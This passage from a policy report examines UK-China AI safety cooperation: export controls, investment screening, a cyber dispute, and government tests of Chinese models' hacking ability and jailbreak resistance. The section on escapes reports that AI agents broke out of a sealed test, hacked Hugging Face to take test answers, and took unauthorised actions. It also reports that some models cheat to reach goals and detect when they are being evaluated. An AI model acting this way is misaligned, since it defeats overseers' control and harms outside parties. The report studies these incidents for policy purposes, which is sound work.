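Exporters need a licence to send listed goods, software and technical knowledge out of Britain, including knowledge shared by email or video call. The lists cover much of the equipment and know-how for making advanced chips, and in April 2024 the government added more semiconductor and quantum technologies. British controls matter less for finished AI chips, because Britain makes few of them. The main restrictions keeping those chips from China are American, and they apply to American-designed chips even in third countries.

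Ministers can also require a licence for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that it may contribute to weapons of mass destruction or, in China's case since 2022, that it may go to the military.

Two exemptions are especially relevant to safety research. Exporters need no licence for listed technology that is in the public domain, meaning that anyone can pass it on without restriction. They also don't need one for basic scientific research, which the rules define as work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not directed at a specific practical aim.

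Britain separately vets people through the Foreign Office's Academic Technology Approval Scheme, which requires many foreign nationals to get a certificate before starting postgraduate study or research in sensitive subjects, including much of computing. Applicants describe their research, funding and past work, and officials consider whether the knowledge could help a foreign weapons programme. Americans, EU citizens and nationals of several other allies are exempt, but Chinese nationals are not. A government team also advises universities on risky foreign partnerships, though universities can ignore the advice.

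The scheme would affect a Chinese scientist who wanted to spend a year in a British AI safety group, but not one who read the group's papers in Beijing or, usually, one who came to London for a two-day conference.

### What a safety project would need

A hotline would usually need no licence. An official who asks a Chinese counterpart to switch off a server is not transferring listed technology, and nobody acquires an asset. An incident report that explains how an attack worked is a harder case, because the control lists include technology for developing "intrusion software", which is roughly software built to get past a computer's defences and take data or run commands. But the entry exempts people who report a flaw to those responsible for fixing it or exchange information needed to respond to an attack.

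So British law would allow Metreweli's two proposals, hotlines and incident reporting, more or less as they stand. British officials might still hesitate because of a Chinese rule. Since September 2021 the Chinese government has required companies that make network products to report flaws in them to the industry ministry within 48 hours. A British engineer who tells a Chinese company about an unfixed flaw should assume that the Chinese state will know about it within two days, and the agencies Britain accuses of hacking might use it.

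A published test method does not need an export licence, because it is in the public domain. AISI released Inspect, its software for running safety evaluations, as open source in May 2024, and Chinese laboratories can download it. This exemption does not cover drafts, so a British researcher might need a licence to send a Chinese co-author an unpublished method for making a model complete hacking tasks.

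A joint evaluation could need a licence, depending on what it tests. If British and Chinese teams test the same open-weight model, neither has to transfer it, because both can download it. The sensitive material is the test and the techniques for getting the model's best performance. A serious biological evaluation contains questions and marking schemes that draw on knowledge of how to make dangerous pathogens, some of which is on the control lists. Software that turns a model into an effective hacking agent could count as software for generating intrusion tools. The exemption for basic research probably would not help, because a safety evaluation has a specific practical aim.

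Tests for loss of control would face fewer legal obstacles. A test of whether a model deceives its operators or tries to avoid a shutdown does not obviously match any entry on the lists. The law is therefore strictest on biological and cyber misuse, where a test can also show people how to cause harm, and most permissive on loss of control, the danger that Britain and China find easiest to describe as shared.

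Where a meeting is held also matters, because export rules apply mainly to knowledge leaving the country. British experts could show visitors in London some things that they would need a licence to email to Beijing. The visitors would still need a licence to take the files home.

These limits restrict universities and companies more than they restrict AISI, because ministers grant the licences and can approve a project they want. AISI's agreements with American developers may constrain it more than the licensing rules do. Its testers learned many of their techniques by working on American models before release, and the developers would expect a say before anyone passed those techniques to China.

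### Dates of restrictions and dates of talks

If Beijing punished Britain in the AI talks for the restrictions, the most likely signs would be a postponed meeting or a text with less friendly wording soon afterwards. The table lists each of the main British measures with the high-level contact closest to it in time.

| British measure | Nearest contact with China |
|---|---|
| November 2023: ministers call in the FTDI purchase | 1–2 November 2023: China signs the Bletchley Declaration |
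| 5 November 2024: order to sell FTDI takes effect | 18 November 2024: Starmer meets Xi at the G20 in Rio |
| 8 May 2025: trade deal with the United States includes terms on supply-chain security | 20 May 2025: AI dialogue in Beijing |
| 20 August 2025: order on graphene know-how | January 2026: Starmer visits Beijing |
| December 2025: sanctions on two Chinese companies over hacking | January 2026: the same visit, with 12 cooperation documents |
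| 25 June 2026: block on the sale of TTG | July 2026: Wang Yi complains to Miliband about security and trade |
| 3 November 2026: cyber assessment names China | 24 November 2026: Wang backs Britain's G20 presidency |
| 23 November 2026: order on TTG's radio know-how | 24 November 2026: the same call |

The May 2025 dispute is a good test of whether British restrictions disrupt the talks, because China's anger was public. Britain had agreed to meet American requirements on steel supply chain security and plant ownership, and China objected that two countries should not make agreements at a third country's expense. The first UK-China AI dialogue still went ahead within a fortnight. The December 2025 sanctions are another test. Guo and Li (2026) report in *UK agency alleges China AI cyberattack threat* that China lodged formal protests in Beijing and London. Starmer was in Beijing the following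 month.

Beijing has suspended talks over unrelated grievances. In July 2024 it halted consultations with Washington on arms control and non-proliferation because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The Foreign Ministry department that handles those consultations also leads the AI dialogue with Britain, so its officials have experience suspending safety talks as a penalty. Published accounts of British-Chinese contacts since 2023 mention no such suspension. Britain's restrictions are much smaller provocations than arms sales to Taiwan, which may fully explain the difference.

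A government can let a channel lapse without cancelling anything. If the AI dialogue did not meet in 2026, that alone would not show whether Beijing had lost interest, London had, or officials were busy with the G20.

The restrictions have taken up time in the meetings. In June 2026 Wang Yi asked Britain to define security boundaries reasonably, according to MLex's *China, UK highlight cooperation in trade, AI at Beijing dialogue* (2026). His request accepted that Britain would have boundaries but disputed where it drew them. London could discuss this and, for example, publish clearer rules on which AI research is off limits, which would also help British researchers who want to work with Chinese colleagues. Three weeks after the request, ministers blocked the TTG sale, which suggests that it had not changed how they judged individual deals.

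### The cyber dispute of November 2026

The sharpest clash so far between the two policies came in a speech on 3 November 2026 by Richard Horne, chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Horne said that China "highly likely has the intent and is best positioned" to use AI against Britain's critical infrastructure and other strategic targets, according to The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026). British intelligence analysts normally use "highly likely" for a probability of roughly 80 to 90%. Horne also called Chinese activity the most sophisticated and sustained cyber challenge Britain faced.

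The NCSC's annual report, published the same day, contained a second forecast that some coverage conflated with the first. The NCSC judged it highly likely that, by 2028, criminals or other attackers would hit critical infrastructure with ransomware involving AI-powered malware. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays. This second forecast was not specifically about China.

Neither judgement depends on AI creating new kinds of attack. Horne said British organisations had tolerated known weaknesses for decades, which attackers could now find and exploit at enormous scale. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC similarly expects AI to make hostile actors faster and more efficient without much changing their goals. On this account, the Chinese state would do more of what Britain already accuses it of doing.

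Mao Ning, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson, responded the next day by accusing Britain of smearing China without evidence and of using claims of cyber attacks, an old pretext, for the new aim of suppressing Chinese AI. Mao said the practice would "damage the UK's credibility in global cooperation on AI safety governance", according to *China expresses 'serious concern' over UK's unfounded 'cyber challenge' claims* (2026), a report in the state newspaper Global Times.

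Mao's statement connects a British security measure to AI safety cooperation more directly than any other Chinese statement on record, but it was a warning about reputation, not a condition. Mao did not threaten to leave any talks, and called AI-related cyber risk a common challenge that needed new rules under the United Nations. Twenty days later, Wang Yi backed the British presidency that Burnham wants to use for an AI safety agreement. But supporting a presidency requires very little of China, and no one has yet asked Beijing for a major concession.

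The complaint about evidence is partly fair. The NCSC bases its assessments on classified intelligence as well as open sources, so outsiders cannot check how it reached its view of Chinese intentions. But China has denied every accusation of this kind, including ones that several governments made together, and it would be expected to deny them whether or not they were true.

Chinese critics also used AISI's own work to criticise Britain. Guo and Li quoted Xiao Xinguang of Antiy, a Chinese security company, who argued that Western states were the ones turning advanced AI into a weapon. Their article cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic was helping the American National Security Agency use its Mythos model for offensive operations, and AISI's disclosure that agents running on OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions during its tests. Neither fact has any bearing on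 whether China hacks British networks, but they make it awkward for Britain to ask Chinese developers for restraint on cyber capability while its closest ally uses the same capability.

The NCSC's warning can support either main position on engagement. If China is the state best able to mount an AI-powered attack, it is the government British officials would most need to reach in a crisis. Metreweli asked for a hotline only a month after Horne's speech. But the warning also strengthens the worry that Beijing would use the line to deny its own attacks, in which case a hotline would help only with accidents and with criminals whom neither government controls.

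### Whether Britain has softened its rules

Linkage could also have persuaded British ministers to relax restrictions in order to improve relations with China. There is some evidence that they relaxed a few, but none that they did so for the sake of AI safety.

RUSI's *Under Burnham, Investment Screening Remains Hard to Predict* reports that the Treasury and other economic departments under Starmer tried to attract investment, particularly from China, partly by trying to lower the risk thresholds for some sectors while staying cautious in the most sensitive ones. It nonetheless found that the screening system was stable. Officials called in 4.4% of the notifications they reviewed in the year to March 2024, 4.5% the next year and 4.4% the year after. China's share of call-ins fell slightly, from 32% to 30%, which could easily be chance when the total is around 50.

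Ministers withdrew the Liverpool order two months before Starmer's visit to Beijing. By 19 February 2026, about three weeks after the visit, they had also withdrawn the graphene order, as the UK government's *Acquisition of tangible and intangible assets held by Versarien Plc* (2026) records. Despite their timing, these withdrawals need not be concessions to China, because an order loses its purpose when the parties abandon a deal. The plan to narrow the AI category is no better as evidence of a concession, since it would help buyers of every nationality and responds to complaints from businesses and law firms.

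Burnham has since moved the unit that screens investments from the Cabinet Office to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. BCLP saw no sign that this would make the government less willing to intervene. Narayan, the AI minister, works in that department and one other. If a Chinese partner in a safety project came into conflict with the act, the ministers responsible for both policies would at least be in the same department. But the department's main job is growth, and both policies may get in the way of that.

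### Pressure from Washington

American pressure has changed British policy on China before, most visibly over Huawei, and the US-UK trade deal of May 2025 put some of that pressure in writing. On AI, the pressure comes mostly from Britain's dependence on American chips, cloud services and early access to American models. American export law applies to much of this technology wherever it is. If a British-Chinese evaluation needed technology that the US government controls, the US could stop it by withholding that technology, without forbidding the evaluation itself.

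American policy towards Chinese models could soon test more directly whether Britain can cooperate with China on AI safety while competing on AI technology. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI presented Kimi K3, a model that could compete with the latest American ones, and promised to release its weights. The American administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese models and threatening sanctions on Chinese developers for alleged theft of intellectual property. At the launch of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai that month, Xi Jinping warned against stretching the idea of national security and called for AI to remain under human control.

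Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) advised Britain not to follow if Washington tightened its restrictions. It argued that a ban would hurt British firms that cannot afford the fees of the largest American laboratories, and cited an estimate from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that about 80% of startups using open models rely on Chinese ones. The estimate leaves out startups that use closed models, so it shows that Chinese models dominate one part of the market, not that British business as a whole depends on them.

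The institute's safety argument is stronger. It wrote that Washington and Beijing were both concentrating on who may have AI models, when the greater danger was what the models do. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face that month were American models running on American chips for an American company, so a ban on Chinese models would not have stopped them. AISI had just found that every model it tested would sometimes cheat to reach a goal, so the country a model came from was a poor guide to its behaviour.

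### The case for and against restricting Chinese models

Someone could accept all of that and still favour some restrictions, because Chinese models carry particular risks even though American models are also dangerous. A developer could train a model to write subtly insecure code for certain kinds of customer, and buyers would find this very hard to detect. Companies that build their products on Chinese models may also come to depend on suppliers that answer to Beijing.

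Open weights reduce the second worry more than the first, because any hidden behaviour would be downloaded with the model. A British company can run a downloaded model on its own servers without sending data to China, and the developer cannot switch it off, though the company would still depend on China for the next version.

How useful a restriction is depends on its purpose. A national ban on Chinese models would do little against misuse, because a criminal who wants an open-weight model for hacking will download it anyway. A limited rule keeping Chinese models out of government systems and critical infrastructure would protect those systems from hidden flaws at a modest cost, and startups could still use the models. Chatham House's objections apply mainly to the national ban.

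A national ban would also harm the talks. Chinese officials have defended open release since Bletchley, and open models are one of China's main ways to influence how other countries use AI. If Britain banned them, Beijing could reasonably see a request to submit models for testing before release as asking Chinese developers to help a country that would not let them sell there. Keeping the market open gives those developers a commercial reason to care what AISI finds.

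The Foreign Office already seems to follow the narrower approach for its own staff. Ben Spencer, a Conservative MP, asked whether the department used any open-weight model from a Chinese developer. According to UK Parliament, Uma Kumaran replied for the government on 2 December 2026 that the department did not make such models "available to staff on our cloud platforms". The answer gives no reason for the policy and does not rule out a Chinese model inside a product bought from a contractor, which may be hard for officials to know about. It also does not bind the rest of government. AISI has to run Chinese models to test them, so a ban across Whitehall would need an exception for AISI, whose staff are best able to find out whether the ban was justified.

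## Chinese safety practice and tests of Chinese models

The case for cooperation rests on the claim that Britain and China share an interest in preventing an AI catastrophe. If they do, Chinese models should be dangerous enough to give both governments something to prevent, and Chinese officials and companies should be giving up money, time or users to reduce the danger, not just making speeches about human control. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have tested several Chinese models, and the results settle the question of danger fairly well, at least for hacking. China's response is harder to judge.

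### Kimi K3 and why open weights matter to Britain

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI tested only the model's cyber attack capabilities between those dates, and published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

Part of the test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. The model has to turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can, and earns points for each stage it reaches. The last stage is running its own code on the victim's machine. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76%, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, which the best models reached on an average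 of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The testers also ran Kimi K3 against "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, but it finished the attack in one of ten attempts. A criminal who could pay for ten attempts might therefore expect one to succeed, but only against a network like this one, which has no defenders or alarms. A real company would probably notice the failed attempts.

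Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, which is the right way to measure what a model can do but not what a criminal could get the public version to do. Someone who asks a public American model to attack a network may be refused or lose their account, so a weaker model that complies could be more useful to them.

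Moonshot has since published the weights of Kimi K3, as TechInformed reported. Anyone in Britain with enough computing power can now run the model and remove whatever safeguards it has, and Moonshot cannot cut off their access. The model is so large that most users would have to rent servers to run it. A hosting company might notice an attack in progress, but this offers little protection.

The best British argument for talking to China about frontier risk is that only the Chinese developer and its regulators can change the outcome before a model is released. After that, Britain can only repair its own systems. With Kimi K3, AISI had a week, limited access and no power to ask for a delay.

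### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Open weights would matter less if Chinese models were years behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. A data analyst could solve some of the tasks, while eight would need a specialist with ten years' experience. AISI also tested the models on simulated networks, including one called The Last Ones.

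CAISI measures a broader range of skills. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ turns any number into a probability. It then estimates the values that best fit the results. In its test of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) put the model at 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. A gap of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times DeepSeek's. On a task where DeepSeek had a 50% chance, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

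CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) applies the same method to the leading open-weight model before Kimi K3. The table shows which earlier American model each Chinese model matched.

| Chinese model | Tester and subject | American model matched | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI, five fields combined | GPT-5 | about 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
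| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI, all fields combined | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, simulated networks | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability, which is worse for safety than the reverse. AISI trusts its network results less than its short-task results, because it has fewer networks than tasks. It thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to improve their performance. The open models were also cheaper to run: an attempt on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, although DeepSeek did not get as far.

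V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, a more flattering result than CAISI's. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing any results, and DeepSeek could not have prepared for some of those tests because they were unpublished.

That is a reason for caution about GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August 2026. Z.ai reported that the model beat two leading American models at finding known flaws and came close to them at exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The security company Irregular then tested it independently. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but it still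 trailed the leading models.

Frontier models have meanwhile advanced, and OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest simulated network AISI has built (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). If open-weight models stayed four to seven months behind the frontier, one could match GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, between March and June 2027, during Britain's G20 presidency. AISI warns against this kind of extrapolation because the open models it tested had caught up only with the frontier as it stood before the big jumps that began in April 2026. March to June 2027 is still a reasonable period for British hospitals and councils to plan around.

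### Resistance to misuse

Chinese models have generally done worse than American ones at refusing dangerous requests. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request so that the model ignores its safety training. Software agents built on the DeepSeek model were also 12 times more likely than those built on American models to follow malicious instructions that attackers had planted in their material.

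Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, used those results to declare that "American AI dominates", and the White House has instructed CAISI to assess "adversary" AI. This makes safety cooperation awkward and gives Chinese officials some reason to distrust the findings. But independent testers have found much the same. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a study from the non-profit research group FAR.AI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with requests about terrorism, cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model blocked every direct request. Under three simple kinds of attack, between 98% and 100% of requests got through, and one of those attacks had been public since the previous DeepSeek model.

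Z.ai has done rather better. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak, and none of the publicly known hijacking attacks worked on it. But it never refused when testers asked it to build an exploit without stating a bad purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often, and in more detail, than the American models. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct, so the result shows that the model was willing to help but is little evidence of whether its help would produce a pathogen.

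The largest gap in this evidence is in biology. Although the published tests extensively cover what Chinese models can do in a computer network, they include very little on what the models can do for someone in a laboratory.

For open-weight models, refusal rates give only a minimum estimate of the danger, since users can remove the refusals. Tests of behaviour can also mislead when a model recognises them, because it may behave differently afterwards. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports Neo Research's finding that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when someone was evaluating them. American models can also detect tests.

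### The Hugging Face break-in and other escapes

The July break-in at Hugging Face, the most serious known incident, began while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability in a sealed environment. According to Chatham House, the models found an unknown flaw in another company's software, moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with an internet connection, and from there broke into Hugging Face and took answers to the test.

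Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. That makes the incident better evidence of a shared danger than any hacking score, because a government cannot deter or negotiate with an attacker that no one sent. The break-in also exposed Chinese companies, since Z.ai and DeepSeek distribute their model weights through Hugging Face. When Hugging Face investigated, guardrails on the American models got in the way, so it used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 instead.

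Chinese models have shown the same tendency on a smaller scale. In August an American firm, Frontier Security, announced that Kimi K3 had escaped from a test environment, and The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) noted similar breaches by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. According to RANE (2026), Frontier Security ran the test using AISI's software, and the model exploited a mistake in the network settings. Some reports gave the impression that the escape happened at AISI.

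Agents took unauthorised actions during AISI's own cyber tests, but AISI stressed that no model had escaped, because the testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' protections. It still described the case as the clearest real-world sign it had seen of risks from autonomy and deception.

Some countries may still handle the danger better than others. OpenAI and AISI both published accounts of their failures, and it is unclear whether a Chinese developer would do the same. An incident-reporting arrangement like the one Metreweli proposed would be one way to find out.

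### What Chinese rules cover

Chinese government documents have discussed loss of control of AI since September 2024. The country's first AI safety framework, issued under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, included the possibility that future AI could acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A September 2025 version added a sudden leap in intelligence to the scenario and made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). This language is more explicit than anything in the readouts of China's meetings with Britain.

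The frameworks are guidance, however, and the binding rules mostly concern other things. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the public in China have had to pass a security assessment and register with regulators. A 2024 technical document lists 31 risks that the assessment should test for. Eight are violations of "core socialist values", ranging from subversion of state power to pornography. The rest concern discrimination, commercial misconduct, individual rights and unreliable answers in sensitive services. The list does not include help with making a pathogen or loss of control. Elsewhere, the document includes a request that developers watch for long-term dangers such as self-replication, but it sets no test for them.

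The duty to register also applies to services for the Chinese public, but it does not obviously apply to publishing weights, which is what matters to Britain. A Chinese chatbot may face stricter checks on its answers about Tiananmen Square than the downloadable version faces on its ability to help with hacking.

Newer measures come a little closer to addressing catastrophic risk. In May 2026 regulators issued guidelines on AI agents that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and that name "operational loss of control" as a risk. The term seems to mean an agent going wrong at work, a more ordinary failure than the takeover described in the frameworks, though the Hugging Face example shows how one could lead towards the other. Chinese standards allow but do not require developers to commission outside safety assessments.

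*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that officials began building a state-led benchmark in July 2026 that deals with conventional concerns such as data leaks and hallucinations. In November Chinese officials announced plans for safety standards covering AI from development to deployment, partly in response to the fear that AI might escape human control. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) found no timetable in reports of the plans. If the standards required tests for dangerous capabilities before a developer published a model's weights, they would do more for British security than any joint statement so far.

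### What developers and laboratories do

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai (then called Zhipu AI), signed voluntary safety commitments through an industry alliance. They promised to test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect their systems and be more open about risks. FAR.AI's results suggest that these commitments guarantee little, because DeepSeek had signed them and its model was still vulnerable to an attack that people had shared on social media.

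Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 is the clearest case of a Chinese company giving something up for safety. It told the public that the model was dangerously good at finding flaws, held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, and let only selected security partners use the model in the meantime. Two weeks is a significant delay in a market where rivals release models every month. But Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws, and it acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the weights once they were released. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models of this kind would speed up the threat, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. His concern was reasonable, though OpenAI sells closed models and its own agents had attacked Hugging Face a few weeks earlier.

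The most serious Chinese testing for catastrophic risk seems to come from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute. The laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, wrote a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for intolerable risk. The laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) tested models in seven areas, including cyber attack, biological and chemical weapons, self-replication and deception. No model crossed a red line, but the laboratory could not rule out that most had passed the yellow line for biology and chemistry.

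These are close to the categories AISI uses, and a British tester would recognise most of the experiments. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the work in February, covering five areas and including harder cyber scenarios. Biological and chemical risk was not among the five, and the published Western tests of Chinese models have the same gap. The laboratory may still do this work but choose not to publish it, as AISI sometimes does. There is no sign that the laboratory's findings can delay another organisation's release.

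### The China AI Safety and Development Association

China's counterpart to AISI, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 on the sidelines of the Paris summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which draws on interviews with dozens of people, describes its main function as representing China in international discussions and advising the government. Unlike AISI, CnAISDA did not appear to be set up to test models.

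The association is a coalition of existing bodies, including Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Tsinghua is at its centre, and the association uses the university's address and telephone number. Its leading figures include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award for computer science; and Xue Lan, who advises China's cabinet. Yao advised on the International AI Safety Report, so British officials already have a way to reach him.

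CnAISDA's relationship to the government is deliberately vague. Its leaders credibly claim official backing, but a promise from them would not bind a ministry or a company, so the association is quite a good partner for discussion but a poor one for an agreement. Several of its members test models, including for whether they would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues, writing in June 2025, found the quality of some of that work hard to judge, though the association may have changed since. For anything that needed laboratory staff, AISI would probably do better to approach the Shanghai laboratory directly.

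### Whether Chinese concern goes beyond words

Sceptics can use this record to build a strong case that Chinese officials talk about human control because it commits them to little and makes China look responsible, which is also part of the pitch for its new international AI organisation. China's binding rules are mostly about speech and social order, while its rules about catastrophe are mostly advisory. It set up an institute to engage with foreigners before it set up one to test models. Singer and colleagues, who are sympathetic to CnAISDA, thought that Beijing backed it mainly to gain a place in global discussions, and that growth came first. When researchers at Anthropic called for AI development to slow down, the state newspaper Global Times called the proposal a "Cold War" tactic.

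The cyber evidence can also be used to argue against a shared interest. On 13 September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously threaten China's critical infrastructure. Horne said much the same about China seven weeks later. Both governments fear AI-assisted hacking, but largely from each other's side, and each may want the capability for itself, which is closer to an arms race than to a common cause.

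A government can put growth first and still want to keep control of its own AI, since losing control would give it no advantage. Chinese officials have slowly done more to address this risk, moving from a paragraph in a 2024 framework to requirements for agents in 2026. They wrote much of this material for Chinese developers and regulators, which suggests that it was not mainly meant to impress foreigners. The Shanghai laboratory's tests would also be an expensive way to improve China's image abroad.

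Most Western countries would also fail the sceptics' standard. President Trump has dismissed warnings about AI to protect America's lead. American developers submit new models for government review voluntarily, and OpenAI's agents escaped during an internal test, before any such review would have begun. British law does not require a safety test before release, and AISI needs developers' consent to see closed models early. Countries that build or host frontier AI normally combine real worry about it with commercial pressure and voluntary rules. China does too, but its models are less resistant to misuse and there is far more censorship.

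Britain and China therefore appear to share an interest in preventing loss of control. A shared interest is plausible on biological weapons, where there is little evidence either way, and doubtful on state hacking. Acting on these interests has required little sacrifice from China so far. Z.ai announced its two-week delay itself, and no published account describes a Chinese regulator holding back an open-weight model because of what hackers or terrorists could do with it. The next Chinese model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra would be a good test of whether a regulator will do so.

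## The argument over whether engagement legitimises Beijing

Even if Britain and China both want to prevent loss of control of AI, Britain might be wrong to meet Chinese officials publicly. Critics worry that engagement legitimises Beijing, meaning that other governments come to accept it as a proper participant in making the rules for AI. The Chinese state uses AI to watch and censor its own citizens, and critics think a British invitation makes it look like a responsible authority on the technology. They add that a government that joins the talks helps write the agreement, and that British ministers will criticise Beijing less when they need its signature.

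These claims need separate evidence, because China could gain prestige from a summit without changing its declaration, and could influence the wording while British ministers continued to condemn repression in Xinjiang.

### The quarrel over the Bletchley invitation

Rishi Sunak's government invited China in September 2023, even though police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. The Independent reported that ministers went ahead because China was a technology superpower. Before the invitation was settled, a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper mocked London for "flip-flopping" over it. China Daily (2023) called the government's lack of autonomy on China "pathetically self-evident".

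An MP asked the technology department how it had assessed the invitation's effect on national security. The answer, published by UK Parliament on 17 October 2023, described no assessment. Ministers said they could not keep the public safe if they were to "exclude one of the leading nations in AI tech", and that they engaged with China where it served the national interest. They did not discuss whether the invitation might improve Beijing's reputation.

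Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, raised that subject nine days later in a letter asking him to withdraw China's invitation to the AI summit. She wrote that China had "used and abused technology to aid its oppression of millions" and that Beijing saw AI as "a means of state control and a tool for national security", according to HuffPost UK's *Liz Truss Savages Rishi Sunak For Inviting China To Artificial Intelligence Summit*. She also argued that no reasonable person expected China to keep to anything agreed at the summit.

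In her letter, Truss objected to the kind of state China is and predicted that it would break its word. The prediction mattered less at Bletchley than it would for a treaty, because the declaration contained very little that anyone could break. Forrest and Devlin (2023) reported in *Liz Truss ‘deeply disturbed’ by Sunak’s invitation to China* that she also thought the decision to remove Huawei from the 5G network should have guided the guest list. That comparison is weak because British networks would have depended on Huawei's equipment for years, and inviting China to a two-day summit created no such dependence.

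Iain Duncan Smith, a former Conservative leader whom China sanctioned in 2021 for criticising its treatment of the Uyghurs, said that the government's stance on China "smells of appeasement". He objected to the summit because engaging "only makes us look weak". This is a worry about Britain's standing more than China's, since Britain could look weak as host without China looking any better.

Some Conservatives who wanted a tougher China policy still supported the invitation. Bob Seeley, a member of the Commons foreign affairs committee, told Forrest and Devlin that it was "broadly good news". He accepted that China might watch what others were doing and then go its own way, and that bad rulers could use AI to detect dissent before it happened. But he expected open and closed societies to compete over AI for the countries in between, such as India and those in the Middle East and South America,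 and he did not want to shut China out before the conversation started.

Sunak defended engagement with China in *UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak's speech on AI*, arguing that no serious strategy could leave out a leading AI power and that AI "does not respect borders". He did not claim that China was trustworthy. He also limited the recognition he gave Chinese officials by keeping them out of the second-day session on testing, which treated China as a country to talk to about danger but not as a partner in checking models.

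After the summit, Horsfall conceded in *For global AI regulation to succeed, China must have a seat* that Truss might well be right about compliance, but argued that Britain was still right to invite China because nobody could solve such problems without its support. Horsfall added that China had regulated AI faster than the United States, the EU or Britain, and cited its new rules on chatbots and synthetic images. Those rules also require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". Citing them in China's favour without mentioning the censorship is a small example of what the critics fear, although a columnist could have done so even if China had not come to Bletchley.

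Britain also hoped to gain standing from the summit. Two days before it opened, Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023) argued that the summit could help Britain assert itself in AI governance if it handled China delicately. China's presence helped make the summit look global, so each government was to some extent adding to the other's prestige.

### What MPs and peers have argued since

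Few people in Parliament now seem to press Truss's version of the objection. When peers discussed global AI governance on 23 June 2026, none of the nine speakers argued that talks would dignify Beijing. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: Global Governance* (2026), one of them pointed out that any international agreement depends on China and the United States being willing to join. Another worried about AI power gathering in the hands of a few states and companies, a concern that applies to Washington and Silicon Valley as much as to Beijing.

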